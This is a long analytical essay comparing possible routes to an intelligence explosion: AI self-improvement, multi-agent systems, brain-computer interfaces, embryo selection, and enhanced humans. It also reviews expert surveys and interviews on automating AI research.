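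English text carries roughly one bit per character, so 78 words a minute is about 8 bits per second before allowing for errors. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported the same rate in 2024 for its first patient, who was moving a cursor. Vinge wrote in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, but three decades later these implants had reached less than a tenth of that rate.

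Memory research has come closest to enhancement. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, while epilepsy patients memorised pictures. They then stimulated the region with patterns that had accompanied successful recall, and the patients' scores rose by about 35%. This shows that an implant can improve a mental function as well as record brain activity. But many people with epilepsy have memory problems, the tests covered only one kind of recall, and no implant has been shown to raise general intelligence.

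### Would a faster connection help?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that healthy people would have little reason to accept the risks of brain surgery, such as bleeding and infection, when they could get most of an implant's benefits from a screen and keyboard. He added that the eyes already send the brain about 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain has evolved to interpret this data. Sending the brain more data would not help people think faster unless the parts that interpret it improved too. Those parts make up most of the brain, so a device that upgraded them would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

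Vinge had noticed part of this difficulty. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but thought that adding a new high-capacity path to the brain's existing ones would be vastly harder. He suggested giving the connection to an embryo so that the brain could develop around it, though this would bring back the 25-year wait.

People who build these devices reply that the slow part is getting information out of the brain. In a 2017 interview with the website Wait But Why, Musk argued that phones have already made people part machine, but that people communicate with their phones through slow thumbs. A faster link, he said, could make AI an extension of human will. Neuralink's stated mission is to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and to "unlock human potential tomorrow". Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, announced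 in January 2026 that it aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. It plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, without implants in brain tissue.

If the Merge Labs approach works, it would answer much of the objection about surgery, but it would not show that slow output limits thinking. If a researcher spends 10% of her day typing and talking to a computer, an implant that made this instantaneous would let her do 11% more work. Licklider lost most of his time to searching and calculating, and software has since sped up both without any implant. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. If they are right, most of the capacity of a faster connection would go unused.

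Even if humans merged successfully with computers, human intelligence might not remain central to further improvement. Vinge's notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), describe a version in which computers supply scalable processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals. Engineers could improve the computers every year, but the brain would stay much the same. After enough rounds of improvement, nearly all the gains would come from the machine, and the process would be hard to distinguish from an AI-driven explosion with a human adviser.

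### How a group can exceed its members

Groups can already do things that no individual can, such as designing a modern computer chip, partly because they divide labour. Specialists get better at their own part of a job, and nobody has to learn all of it. Groups also share memory through written records, which let them build on knowledge that no living member remembers.

A group can also correct its members' errors. If three advisers each answer correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven advisers, it is right 92% of the time. If the advisers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many there are. This matters for AI because a thousand copies of one model are likely to share many of the same weaknesses.

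None of this causes an intelligence explosion by itself. A company that doubles its staff may get twice as much done, but its next doubling is no easier. To start a feedback loop, the group would have to use its gains to improve its tools, its members or the way it works together. The cooperation mechanism that Genewein and colleagues describe would be one such loop. If each round of specialisation freed enough resources to support 10% more agents, and each larger group could specialise further for the same percentage gain, the group would grow tenfold in about 25 rounds.

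The effort of coordinating many agents could stop this kind of intelligence explosion early. If every agent had to consult every other, 100 agents would need 4,950 conversations and 1,000 agents about 500,000. Human organisations avoid most of these conversations by using layers of managers, who pass on only part of what they know. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, which would reduce the need for layers. They consider it an open question whether a group made from a single model can gain much from working together.

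### Waking networks and the global brain

In 1993 Vinge suggested that a large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. If computers were embedded in enough objects, he wrote, it might seem as if all our artefacts had suddenly awakened. He also proposed more practical steps, such as software that would let a team work as a "combination organism", with better rules for meetings and shared databases. By 2010 he had added "Digital Gaia", a world filled with tiny networked sensors and processors, and called it a credible path to the singularity.

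Other writers call a worldwide network of people and machines a "global brain". In the 1990s, the researchers Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed making the World Wide Web more like one. Links would grow stronger when people used them and weaker when they didn't, much as connections between neurons change with use. The web would learn from its users' behaviour without anyone directing it.

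The analogy leaves out most of what a brain does. A network can learn which pages belong together without having any goals or any way to act. Vinge also did not specify what tests would show that a network had woken up. The internet, which now links billions of people, is a large test of the weaker claim that connection speeds up discovery enough to set off an explosion. It has made scientists' work much easier, yet sustaining Moore's law came to require many more researchers over the same decades. That number might have grown even faster without the internet, but the gains from connecting people have not obviously been self-reinforcing.

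Vinge also acknowledged in 2010 that, however good the network, its human side is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

### A social explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the best-known recent case for a social explosion in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They argue that the traditional picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They expect the next explosion to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Each copy could do the same, and the groups would dissolve once they had solved the problem.

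As part of their evidence, Evans and colleagues describe earlier intelligence explosions as new forms of social organisation, not improvements to individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy. Evans and colleagues also claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat, but this is contested. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

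The other evidence comes from AI models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, asked and answered its own questions far more often across 8,262 problems than an ordinary model built on the same base, even after allowing for the length of the text. It also switched between points of view more often. Another AI model did most of the labelling of these behaviours, though its labels agreed substantially with a human's.

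To test whether this style helps, Kim, Lai and colleagues took a small version of the model and amplified a pattern of activity that tends to accompany expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The share of 1,024 arithmetic puzzles it solved rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern lowered the share to 23.8%. The effect is large, but it concerns one small model and one kind of puzzle. Amplifying the pattern also made the model check its work much more often, which might explain the gain without a "society".

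The result also complicates the larger argument, because these experiments used only one model. If a single model can get the benefits of debate by arguing with itself, there may be less reason to build a society of separate agents.

Evans and colleagues also point to "centaurs", teams of people and AI, as part of the explosion. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that such teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and lose when the AI was. This suggests that centaurs may become less useful as AI improves, though the teams did better on creative tasks than on decisions.

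The *Science* article presents Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, as an early glimpse of agent societies. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook a "uniquely messy corpus" and warns that apparent agents in a related online discussion could have been humans pretending to be AI.

Supervision would also become difficult. A trillion agents would be 125 for every person alive, so a person overseeing an equal share would have less than four minutes per agent in an eight-hour day. Evans and colleagues propose that institutions do much of this work, with AI systems that check one another and defined roles like those in a courtroom, some of which people would keep.

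The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects to such arguments on the grounds that groups can be stupid as well as intelligent. It cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well, and suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out. This is a guess, but the *Science* article has no measurement that would rule it out. The article also uses "intelligence explosion" loosely, for any major new form of collective thinking. Language and writing were enormous changes that took thousands of years to spread, and Evans and colleagues do not estimate how much faster the next one would be or show that its gains would keep accelerating.

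### Groups of agents against a single agent

Researchers can test part of the social argument by comparing a group of AI agents with a single agent, but unequal computing can easily skew the comparison. Five agents that debate for two rounds call the model about ten times, while a single agent may call it once, so any better result from the group could come from the extra computing rather than the debate.

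Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies with this problem in mind. In one of them, discussion made a group of five agents worse. A simple vote on their first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after debate. Debate still beat a single attempt, which was right 67.0% of the time on average, so whether it seems to help depends on the comparison. Across the audit, groups scored about 4 percentage points lower than single agents that could also make several attempts or had a matched budget.

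The audit includes a simple model of why discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of being corrected and a right agent has a 10% chance of being talked out of its answer. The share of right answers then moves towards 75%, wherever it starts. After one round, agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, while agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. Debate therefore helps weak agents but hurts strong ones, unless the strong ones are also harder to mislead.

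*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of agent group on questions that required linking several facts, giving each the same total amount of reasoning text. The single agent did best or was statistically tied with the best, except at the smallest budget, where no system could reason usefully. Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, which implies that one agent's summary for another cannot contain more information about the answer than the original material, and may contain less. Their explanation assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything in front of it. Real models overlook things in long or confusing material, so a group that divides the reading could still do better.

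The task matters at least as much as the number of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and type of group with matched computing budgets. Groups with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every type of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, which weakens the case that groups will multiply the abilities of ever stronger models.

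Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that agents amplified errors 17-fold when they worked separately and nobody reviewed their results, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the results. Their findings support Evans and colleagues' view that organisation matters, but not the hope that larger societies of agents will be smarter in general.

An AI company in a hurry would also apply a less strict test than equal computing. Ten agents that each spend a day on one part of a project may use more computing than a single agent that takes ten days, but they finish nine days sooner. If the project is a better AI model, this shortens the generation time, which could matter more to an explosion than the extra computing. Adding agents saves this time only on work that can be divided, like the financial analysis. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the other nine agents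 would mostly have to wait.

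## Machines or enhanced humans: the arguments compared

A company can speed up an AI project by adding more agents, but no one can make children grow up faster. The table compares the routes on cycle time, closeness to a working improvement loop, gain per cycle, and the point where improvement would stop.

| Route | Distance to a working loop | Gain per cycle | Time per cycle | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
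| Self-editing program | Works now, but only on the software around a fixed model | Small: coding score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, at most 11 points of it from better self-editing | About 4 hours | What the fixed model can do |
| Automated AI research | AI led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026 | About 30% in software efficiency, at today's threefold a year | About 3 months | Perhaps a 10¹²-fold rise in effective compute |
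| Better chips and more factories | AI helps with a few design steps | About five doublings in chip performance per doubling of research inputs | Many months for chips, years for factories | Perhaps 10¹¹-fold on Earth |
| Whole brain emulation | Experts' median date for a human is 2125 | More and faster copies, but no smarter without editing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Embryo selection | On sale | 7 IQ points, by one company's claim | 25 years or more | About 24 points from a thousand embryos, more with repeated selection |
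| Drugs | On sale | The equivalent of 2–3 IQ points at best | Hours | Gains wear off and do not build up |
| Brain–computer interfaces | In trials with patients | None yet for healthy people | Unknown | The brain's own speed |
| Networks of minds | In use | From 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent, depending on the task | Unknown | The cost of coordination |

The gains are in different units, so the table can't show whether 7 IQ points matter more than a 30% rise in software efficiency. Cycle times are easier to compare. By the time children selected as embryos in 2026 turn 25, a laboratory that trained a new model every three months would have completed about a hundred cycles.

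Which route arrives first therefore depends mostly on how many more generations the machines need. Suppose AI needs 40 more before it can run its own research. At three months each, that takes ten years. For selected children to grow up first, the average AI generation would have to last more than seven and a half months. A method that worked on adults would have a better chance, but nobody has a drug, an implant or a gene therapy that makes healthy adults much more intelligent.

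### The case for machines

Yudkowsky (2008) compared machines with enhanced humans in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he had drafted two years earlier. He took an extreme proposal, in which people who are nervous about AI scan a human brain into a computer and carefully upgrade it until it is superintelligent. He argued that somebody would almost certainly build an AI before this project succeeded:

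1. A computer that simulates a messy biological brain in full detail needs far more power than the brain itself.
2. Anyone who can scan a brain that finely will have had detailed pictures of its circuits for years.
3. To upgrade the scanned mind, researchers must understand how the brain's functions produce intelligence.
4. By that time they would have more computing power, and probably more knowledge, than they need to build an AI.

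Yudkowsky wrote that building a machine intelligence will in the end be easier than enhancing humans, just as it is easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or fit it with jet engines.

So far his prediction has held up better than his reasoning. AI is well ahead of emulation, but its builders needed little theory of intelligence and almost no help from brain scans. The third step also applies only to upgrading a mind, not to copying one or running it faster. Embryo selection avoids the argument entirely because it can raise intelligence without a theory of how intelligence works, just as breeders can produce bigger birds without knowing aerodynamics. However, there are limits to how much selection can improve a mind.

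Machines have other advantages over enhanced humans. A developer can copy a trained model with everything it has learned, while every enhanced child has to be taught from the beginning. Yudkowsky pointed out that even geniuses take years to master their subjects, and that an enhancement strong enough to shorten those years would be harder to achieve. Engineers can also test thousands of changes to a network and delete the versions that turn out worse. Enhancement requires trials on people, and an embryo cannot consent to one. Yudkowsky feared that regulators would refuse to approve such experiments at all. This last advantage comes from the law, so governments could reduce it by requiring long trials for AI as well.

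Financial incentives also favor AI over enhancement. Muehlhauser and Salamon expected demand for AI to grow as it matched people at more kinds of work, because employers would want cheaper and more reliable workers. They also expected companies and governments to compete to build human-level AI first once it looked close. Enhancement has paying customers too, but a clinic earns nothing extra if a child it helped to select becomes a brilliant scientist 30 years later. An AI company can sell a better model within weeks of finishing it and also use it in its own research.

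Yudkowsky also doubted that the likely kinds of enhancement would achieve enough. He said that the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. A treatment that raised an average person's IQ to 140 would not give humanity any ability it lacked, because people that clever already exist. He suggested that the time and effort might be better spent finding an extremely intelligent person and setting them to work on the problem.

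Yudkowsky's objection is too strong. A treatment that raised a large group's average intelligence would greatly increase the number of exceptional scientists, who could speed up research even if none of them surpassed Einstein. His objection does hold for problems that no existing human could solve in any amount of time, though nobody knows which problems those are.

### The case for starting with brains

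Vinge had instead concluded in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a superhuman machine, because amplification starts from minds that already work. He admitted that his precedents for this approach were conjectural. One was the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an addition to a more primitive kind of life made of growing crystals. This precedent fits poorly with a plan to keep humans involved, because in Cairns-Smith's theory the newer form of life eventually replaced the crystals.

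Most of the projects Vinge had in mind were better interfaces and networks. These were easier to start than AI, and billions of people now use them. But nearly all the improvement since 1993 has been in the computers, so this approach has not given people superhuman minds of their own.

Biological enhancement also has the advantage that modest gains, such as those from embryo selection, require no theory of intelligence. In 2014 this seemed to set biology apart from AI. According to the summary of Bostrom's book in *SRG 4*, biological enhancement and brain emulation were both likely to succeed after enough gradual progress, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve a sudden jump. Much of that contrast has since disappeared, because engineers can improve trained networks step by step without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky had already worried that researchers would accumulate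 working algorithms in this way, without understanding the whole system, and would wrongly believe that it was friendly.

The strongest argument for enhancement is that an enhanced person would start with ordinary human emotions, relationships and moral feelings, while the builders of an AI have to create something equivalent and then check that they succeeded. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes humans as "pre-aligned" for this reason. Another page on the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have some ability to tell which other people are kind.

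Vinge was much less reassured. He had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but some of his own suggestions frightened him. He warned that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. A mind that engineers built from scratch might be more benign. But this would be an advantage only if the engineers could choose the mind's motives, and today's developers cannot fully verify the goals of the networks they train.

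Yudkowsky worried that the further an enhanced brain gets from its natural design, the greater the risk that its owner will go mad. All the brain's complex machinery evolved to work within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of a few neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. An AI's designers could in principle include safety margins that evolution never gave the brain.

Both concerns grow with the size of the enhancement. A person whose parents chose among their own embryos for a gain of 7 IQ points has a combination of genes that could have arisen without selection, so there is little reason to expect unusual values or a fragile mind. Someone with hundreds of edited genes, or an emulated brain after years of rewiring, would be a new kind of mind. The argument from values is therefore most convincing for the weakest enhancements, which are also the least able to start an intelligence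 explosion.

### Wanting enhancement first while expecting AI

Someone who finds the argument from values convincing may still expect machines to arrive first. Yudkowsky advised people to ask whether a route is possible before asking whether it is desirable, so that they don't become attached to an option they never had. In 2008 he mostly favoured AI on feasibility. He had considered working on both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career, and chose AI because he didn't expect useful enhancement to arrive in time.

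He also refused to postpone work on AI safety until enhanced people could do it. He reasoned that early safety work would have done no harm if enhancement turned out to be much easier than AI, but that waiting could be fatal if AI was easier. He thought it possible for "mere fallible humans" to build an AI that was safe for everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think humans are anywhere near that goal. On their website, they say the alignment problem (how to build a superintelligence whose goals are safe for humanity) looks solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who mistook the feeling of understanding how to make gold for actual understanding. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting plans to work when they won't. Such people would be valuable because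 the first superintelligence may leave no chance to learn from a mistake. But it is far from certain that higher intelligence would bring this self-knowledge. Einstein spent decades trying unsuccessfully to develop a unified theory of physics.

Yudkowsky and Soares still do not expect enhanced humans to win a race against AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No" and compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but the car will be built first. Yudkowsky and Soares propose shutting down the companies that develop the most advanced AI, then giving a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment.

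The pause would have to be very long. If the first strongly enhanced children were born in 2035, they would turn 25 in 2060, and ten to twenty years of research would take them to 2070 or 2080. Enhancing adults could save most of the 25 years spent growing up, and the reading list in *If Anyone Builds It* includes proposals for editing adult brains. A shorter pause might be enough if AI tools designed only for biology sped up the work, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but children would still take just as long to grow up.

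Yudkowsky's own chapter contains the most serious objection to this plan. He wrote that a small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing down a dangerous one takes a broad movement, and halting it tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. Vinge thought the same, arguing that each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a ban would only guarantee that somebody else got it first. Yudkowsky and Soares now think the alternative to a halt is extinction, which would justify attempting one despite the difficulty but would not make it any more likely to hold for decades.

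### Would enhanced people build dangerous AI sooner?

Even if a pause gave enhancement time to work, some of the enhanced people might choose to build AI. In the blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) considers this objection from the point of view of someone who works on human intelligence amplification. tsvibt concedes that more clever people would mean more people working on dangerous AI, but argues that amplification would still lower the risk overall.

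One of its arguments is a version of the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Ord proposed for judging whether people favour the status quo out of habit. If making everyone less intelligent would not lower the risk from AI, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk. tsvibt does not claim this is a proof. The first premise is doubtful, because a less intelligent population might have taken another century to invent advanced AI. It might also have handled the invention worse, but the test doesn't show which effect is larger.

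A better argument is that building safe AI takes more insight than building dangerous AI. A commenter in *why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans* agrees that it probably takes more intelligence to build an aligned superintelligence than a random one. This supports enhancement only if greater intelligence helps safety research much more than it helps the rest of AI research. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and a reliable way of making it safe is thirty years away. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, dangerous AI would arrive in five years and the safety method in fifteen. If they only doubled the speed of other AI research, they would have to speed up safety research more than sixfold for the safety method to arrive first.

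There is some reason to expect an unequal effect. People can make AI more powerful by trial and error, since most failures are harmless, but tsvibt and Yudkowsky both expect the first failure to align a superintelligence to be fatal. If they are right, alignment depends on getting the theory right in advance. A shortage of computing power for experiments might also hold back ordinary AI research more than safety research, though nobody has measured the difference. The example requires a factor of three between the two fields, which is a lot to assume.

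tsvibt also expects a society with millions of geniuses to have less need for AI, because people could cure cancer and ageing themselves. That would weaken one public justification for the risk. It would do less about the commercial and military rivalry that Vinge described, since a country with many brilliant scientists can still fear that another country will build a superintelligence first.

tsvibt suggests that sufficiently intelligent AI researchers would recognise that they were building something lethal and might refuse to take part, and that a large number of obviously smarter critics would make it harder for the others to carry on. tsvibt admits that very intelligent people can still deceive themselves when they have a reason to. The argument also assumes that advanced AI would be lethal, which many capable researchers dispute. Greater intelligence would not bring people round to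 tsvibt's view if these researchers are right, and even if they are wrong, their intelligence has not yet been enough to show them why.

Finally, the result depends on who gets the enhancement. tsvibt argues that a widely available method would strengthen the majority who oppose reckless AI development, but accepts that one available only to a few could help a minority evade the rules. Yudkowsky asked how much damage a single malicious enhanced person could do, and whether such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would enhance people slowly, choose those who were visibly altruistic, and place them in carefully designed institutions. They accept that a group assigned to create a superintelligence could still try to seize power.

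### How the routes affect one another

Research on one route often helps another, as AI has already helped brain mapping. Vinge expected AI and amplification to benefit from each other's advances, and Pearce describes a loop of "mutual enhancement" in which people use specialised AI to debug their genes. Enhanced scientists could in turn speed up AI research as well as genetics.

These exchanges probably favour machines. An AI developer can use an idea from brain research within months, before biologists have finished with it, whereas a discovery that AI makes about human genes takes decades to produce an adult scientist. *If Anyone Builds It* raises this problem for brain–computer interfaces, where a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge might inspire AI researchers long before anyone could load a skill into a person's head. Even an enhancement project that began as an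 alternative to AI could therefore speed up AI development.

The number of routes also affects the chance that at least one will succeed. Suppose three routes each have a 30% chance of producing superintelligence by some date. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. If they all depend on the same thing and so succeed or fail together, it is still 30%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a common obstacle, such as a long stall in computer hardware, blocks all three, and that each independently has a 60% chance if it doesn't. Each route's overall chance is again 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%.

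The extra routes also matter less when one route is much more likely to succeed than the others. If AI has a 90% chance and two independent alternatives have 5% each, the alternatives raise the total only to 91%. If hardware stopped improving, most of the other routes would be delayed along with AI, but not embryo selection, which needs little computing power. Selection would add the most to the total in that case, or if governments had halted AI.

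## What surveys and published opinion show about the favoured route

How much the other routes matter depends on how far ahead AI is, which experts could presumably help judge. Several groups of researchers have polled experts about how to build human-level AI, or about whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, but apparently nobody has asked one group of experts to compare all the routes.

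### The "most popular option"

A copy of Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity archived in September 2014 describes seed AI as "the most popular option for organizations trying to advance the singularity". The sentence has no source and is tagged "citation needed". In a later copy, from 2017 or afterwards, it still has no source, and someone had added a second tag to ask which organisations it meant.

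The mirror site EncycloSearch has a newer version without either tag, in which seed AI is the most popular option "among the hypotheses that would advance the singularity". This changes the claim from what organisations worked on to how popular an idea was, with no indication of who held it. Wikipedia's editors have since removed the sentence.

The claim may have started as a much weaker one. In the 2014 copy, a nearby sentence about the several paths to an explosion footnotes a page called "What is the Singularity?" by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found. A blog post with the same title, *What is the Singularity?* (2010), is probably a copy of that page, because it refers to "our" *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the chapter in which Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of seed AI. The post lists AI, brain–computer interfaces, biological augmentation, genetic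 engineering and brain emulation, and calls AI "probably" the most commonly mentioned of them.

The Wikipedia claim may have come from this post, but that is a guess, since the footnote belongs to a different sentence. If so, the claim differs a good deal from its source. People can mention a technology often because it frightens them or makes a good story. The post was also about AI in general, and seed AI is only one kind.

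The Institute did not always rank the routes even this loosely. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* quotes an earlier description in which smarter-than-human intelligence might come from brain enhancement, direct links between brains and computers, or AI, in no particular order.

The original Wikipedia sentence may have been true if read literally. Few organisations were openly trying to bring about a singularity, and those that named seed AI as a goal included the Singularity Institute, OpenCog and Adaptive AI. The Singularity Institute was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so its choice of route was unsurprising. A count of such groups would have shown what a few enthusiasts preferred, and it would be out of date now that the largest projects are automating AI research instead.

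### Polls about how to build human-level AI

Two early polls asked about methods. Sandberg and Bostrom ran the first at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011 and published it as *Machine Intelligence Survey*. The 35 respondents gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. They disagreed about whether the first such machine would be closely modelled on the brain or designed from scratch, and the report left both possibilities open. A sample this small, drawn entirely from people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, could hardly support a firmer conclusion.

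The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked four groups which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could choose any number of approaches from a long list that included whole brain emulation.

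| Group | Asked | Answered | Response rate | Chose whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | not given |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford | 111 | 72 | 65% | 46% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | not given |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 0% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 29% |

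The overall figure of 29% for emulation therefore averages groups with very different views. About 33 of the roughly 49 people who chose it came from the Oxford conferences, and none were among the most-cited authors. Bostrom and Sandberg, whose institute helped host the Oxford meetings, had written the standard roadmap for emulation four years earlier, so attendees were probably more interested in emulation than most AI researchers. If Müller and Bostrom had approached twice as many of the most-cited authors and half as many conference-goers, the combined share would have fallen sharply.

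The zero also doesn't prove that leading researchers had ruled emulation out. When nobody in a random sample of 29 chooses an option, up to about 10% of the population might still favour it. The 71 of 100 authors who did not reply may also have thought differently from those who did.

We can now test the experts' judgement by comparing the rest of the list with what happened. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, with 48%. Designs that combine separate modules for abilities such as memory and planning got 42%, as did algorithms discovered through neuroscience. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Today's leading systems combine those three. About a third of respondents also chose methods that nobody had yet thought of.

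Respondents could choose several approaches, and many included neural networks, so they were not badly wrong. But their ranking gave little indication of the lead that neural networks would soon take. Müller and Bostrom collected the last answers in 2013, when such networks had only recently begun to win image-recognition contests. A ranking of routes to an explosion would be at least as hard to get right, because people would have to compare technologies from several sciences.

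The list also left out most of the routes. It covered only ways to build a machine, which excluded drugs, embryo selection and brain–computer interfaces. A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person might be no better than its makers at designing a successor.

A later question was more relevant to an intelligence explosion. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that human-level machine intelligence existed and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%, or 5% and 50% among the most-cited authors. Only the two-year figure is much use as evidence about an explosion, because 30 years of ordinary progress could take machines far past people without any feedback loop. On this evidence, most respondents in 2013 expected superintelligence to follow human-level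 AI eventually, but not quickly.

### Surveys about whether an explosion is likely

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the explosion argument itself. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied.

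Some respondents read a short version of the argument and judged how likely it was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
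|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

These figures can be summarised to favour either side. Half of the researchers gave the argument at least a roughly even chance, and half thought it unlikely. The most common answer was the most sceptical one. If each researcher's true estimate was the midpoint of the range they chose, the average would be about 43%. That is high for an event that would speed up all technological progress tenfold, but it does not mean that researchers as a group expected it.

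Respondents remained split roughly in half in later surveys. AI Impacts reported in 2022 that 54% of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues widened the sample to six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, from about 15% of those invited (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A small majority again chose "about even" or above.

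This stability is odd, because the same researchers' timelines changed a lot. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may explain much of the change. It evidently persuaded many researchers that capable AI was closer, but not that such AI would then improve itself rapidly. Those views are reasonable together, since rapid self-improvement depends on diminishing returns and access to computing power, and a good chatbot is little evidence about either. All three surveys also came before AI systems wrote most of the code at any leading laboratory, so the respondents had much less evidence about the self-improvement loop than researchers have now.

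These surveys cover only one route. The argument begins with AI systems that do nearly all research, so respondents who expected edited humans or emulated brains to start an explosion could not say so. Respondents who doubted that AI would ever reach that stage could still answer "quite likely", because the argument concerns what would happen if it did. The results therefore measure how likely respondents think the feedback loop is once research is automated. They do not show whether researchers expect that automation to happen or favour AI over other routes.

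It would also be a mistake to read an answer of "quite unlikely" as support for human enhancement. Most objections to a rapid AI explosion, such as that experiments take a fixed time and that ideas get harder to find, also apply to enhanced human researchers.

### Interviews with people close to the work

Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to far fewer people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but asked them to explain their reasons. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, each for 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

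Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make the other risks worse by bringing them sooner. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Sixteen of the 25 transcripts also contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so this result does not show near-unanimous belief in an explosion. At least 11 people must have both named automation as a top risk and expressed such doubts. These positions are compatible, because a person can worry a great deal about something they consider unlikely, and automated research could be dangerous even if progress only doubled in speed.

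Eleven of the researchers interviewed raised computing power as a possible limit, and five raised data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI can already produce plenty of ideas, and that the hard part is recognising the bad ones. A PhD student added that experienced people are also poor at this, and that a model trained on typical research may learn to produce typical ideas, when the valuable ones are exceptions.

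Field and colleagues found that most researchers at the companies saw a fairly direct path from steady improvements to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a new idea. The academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth.

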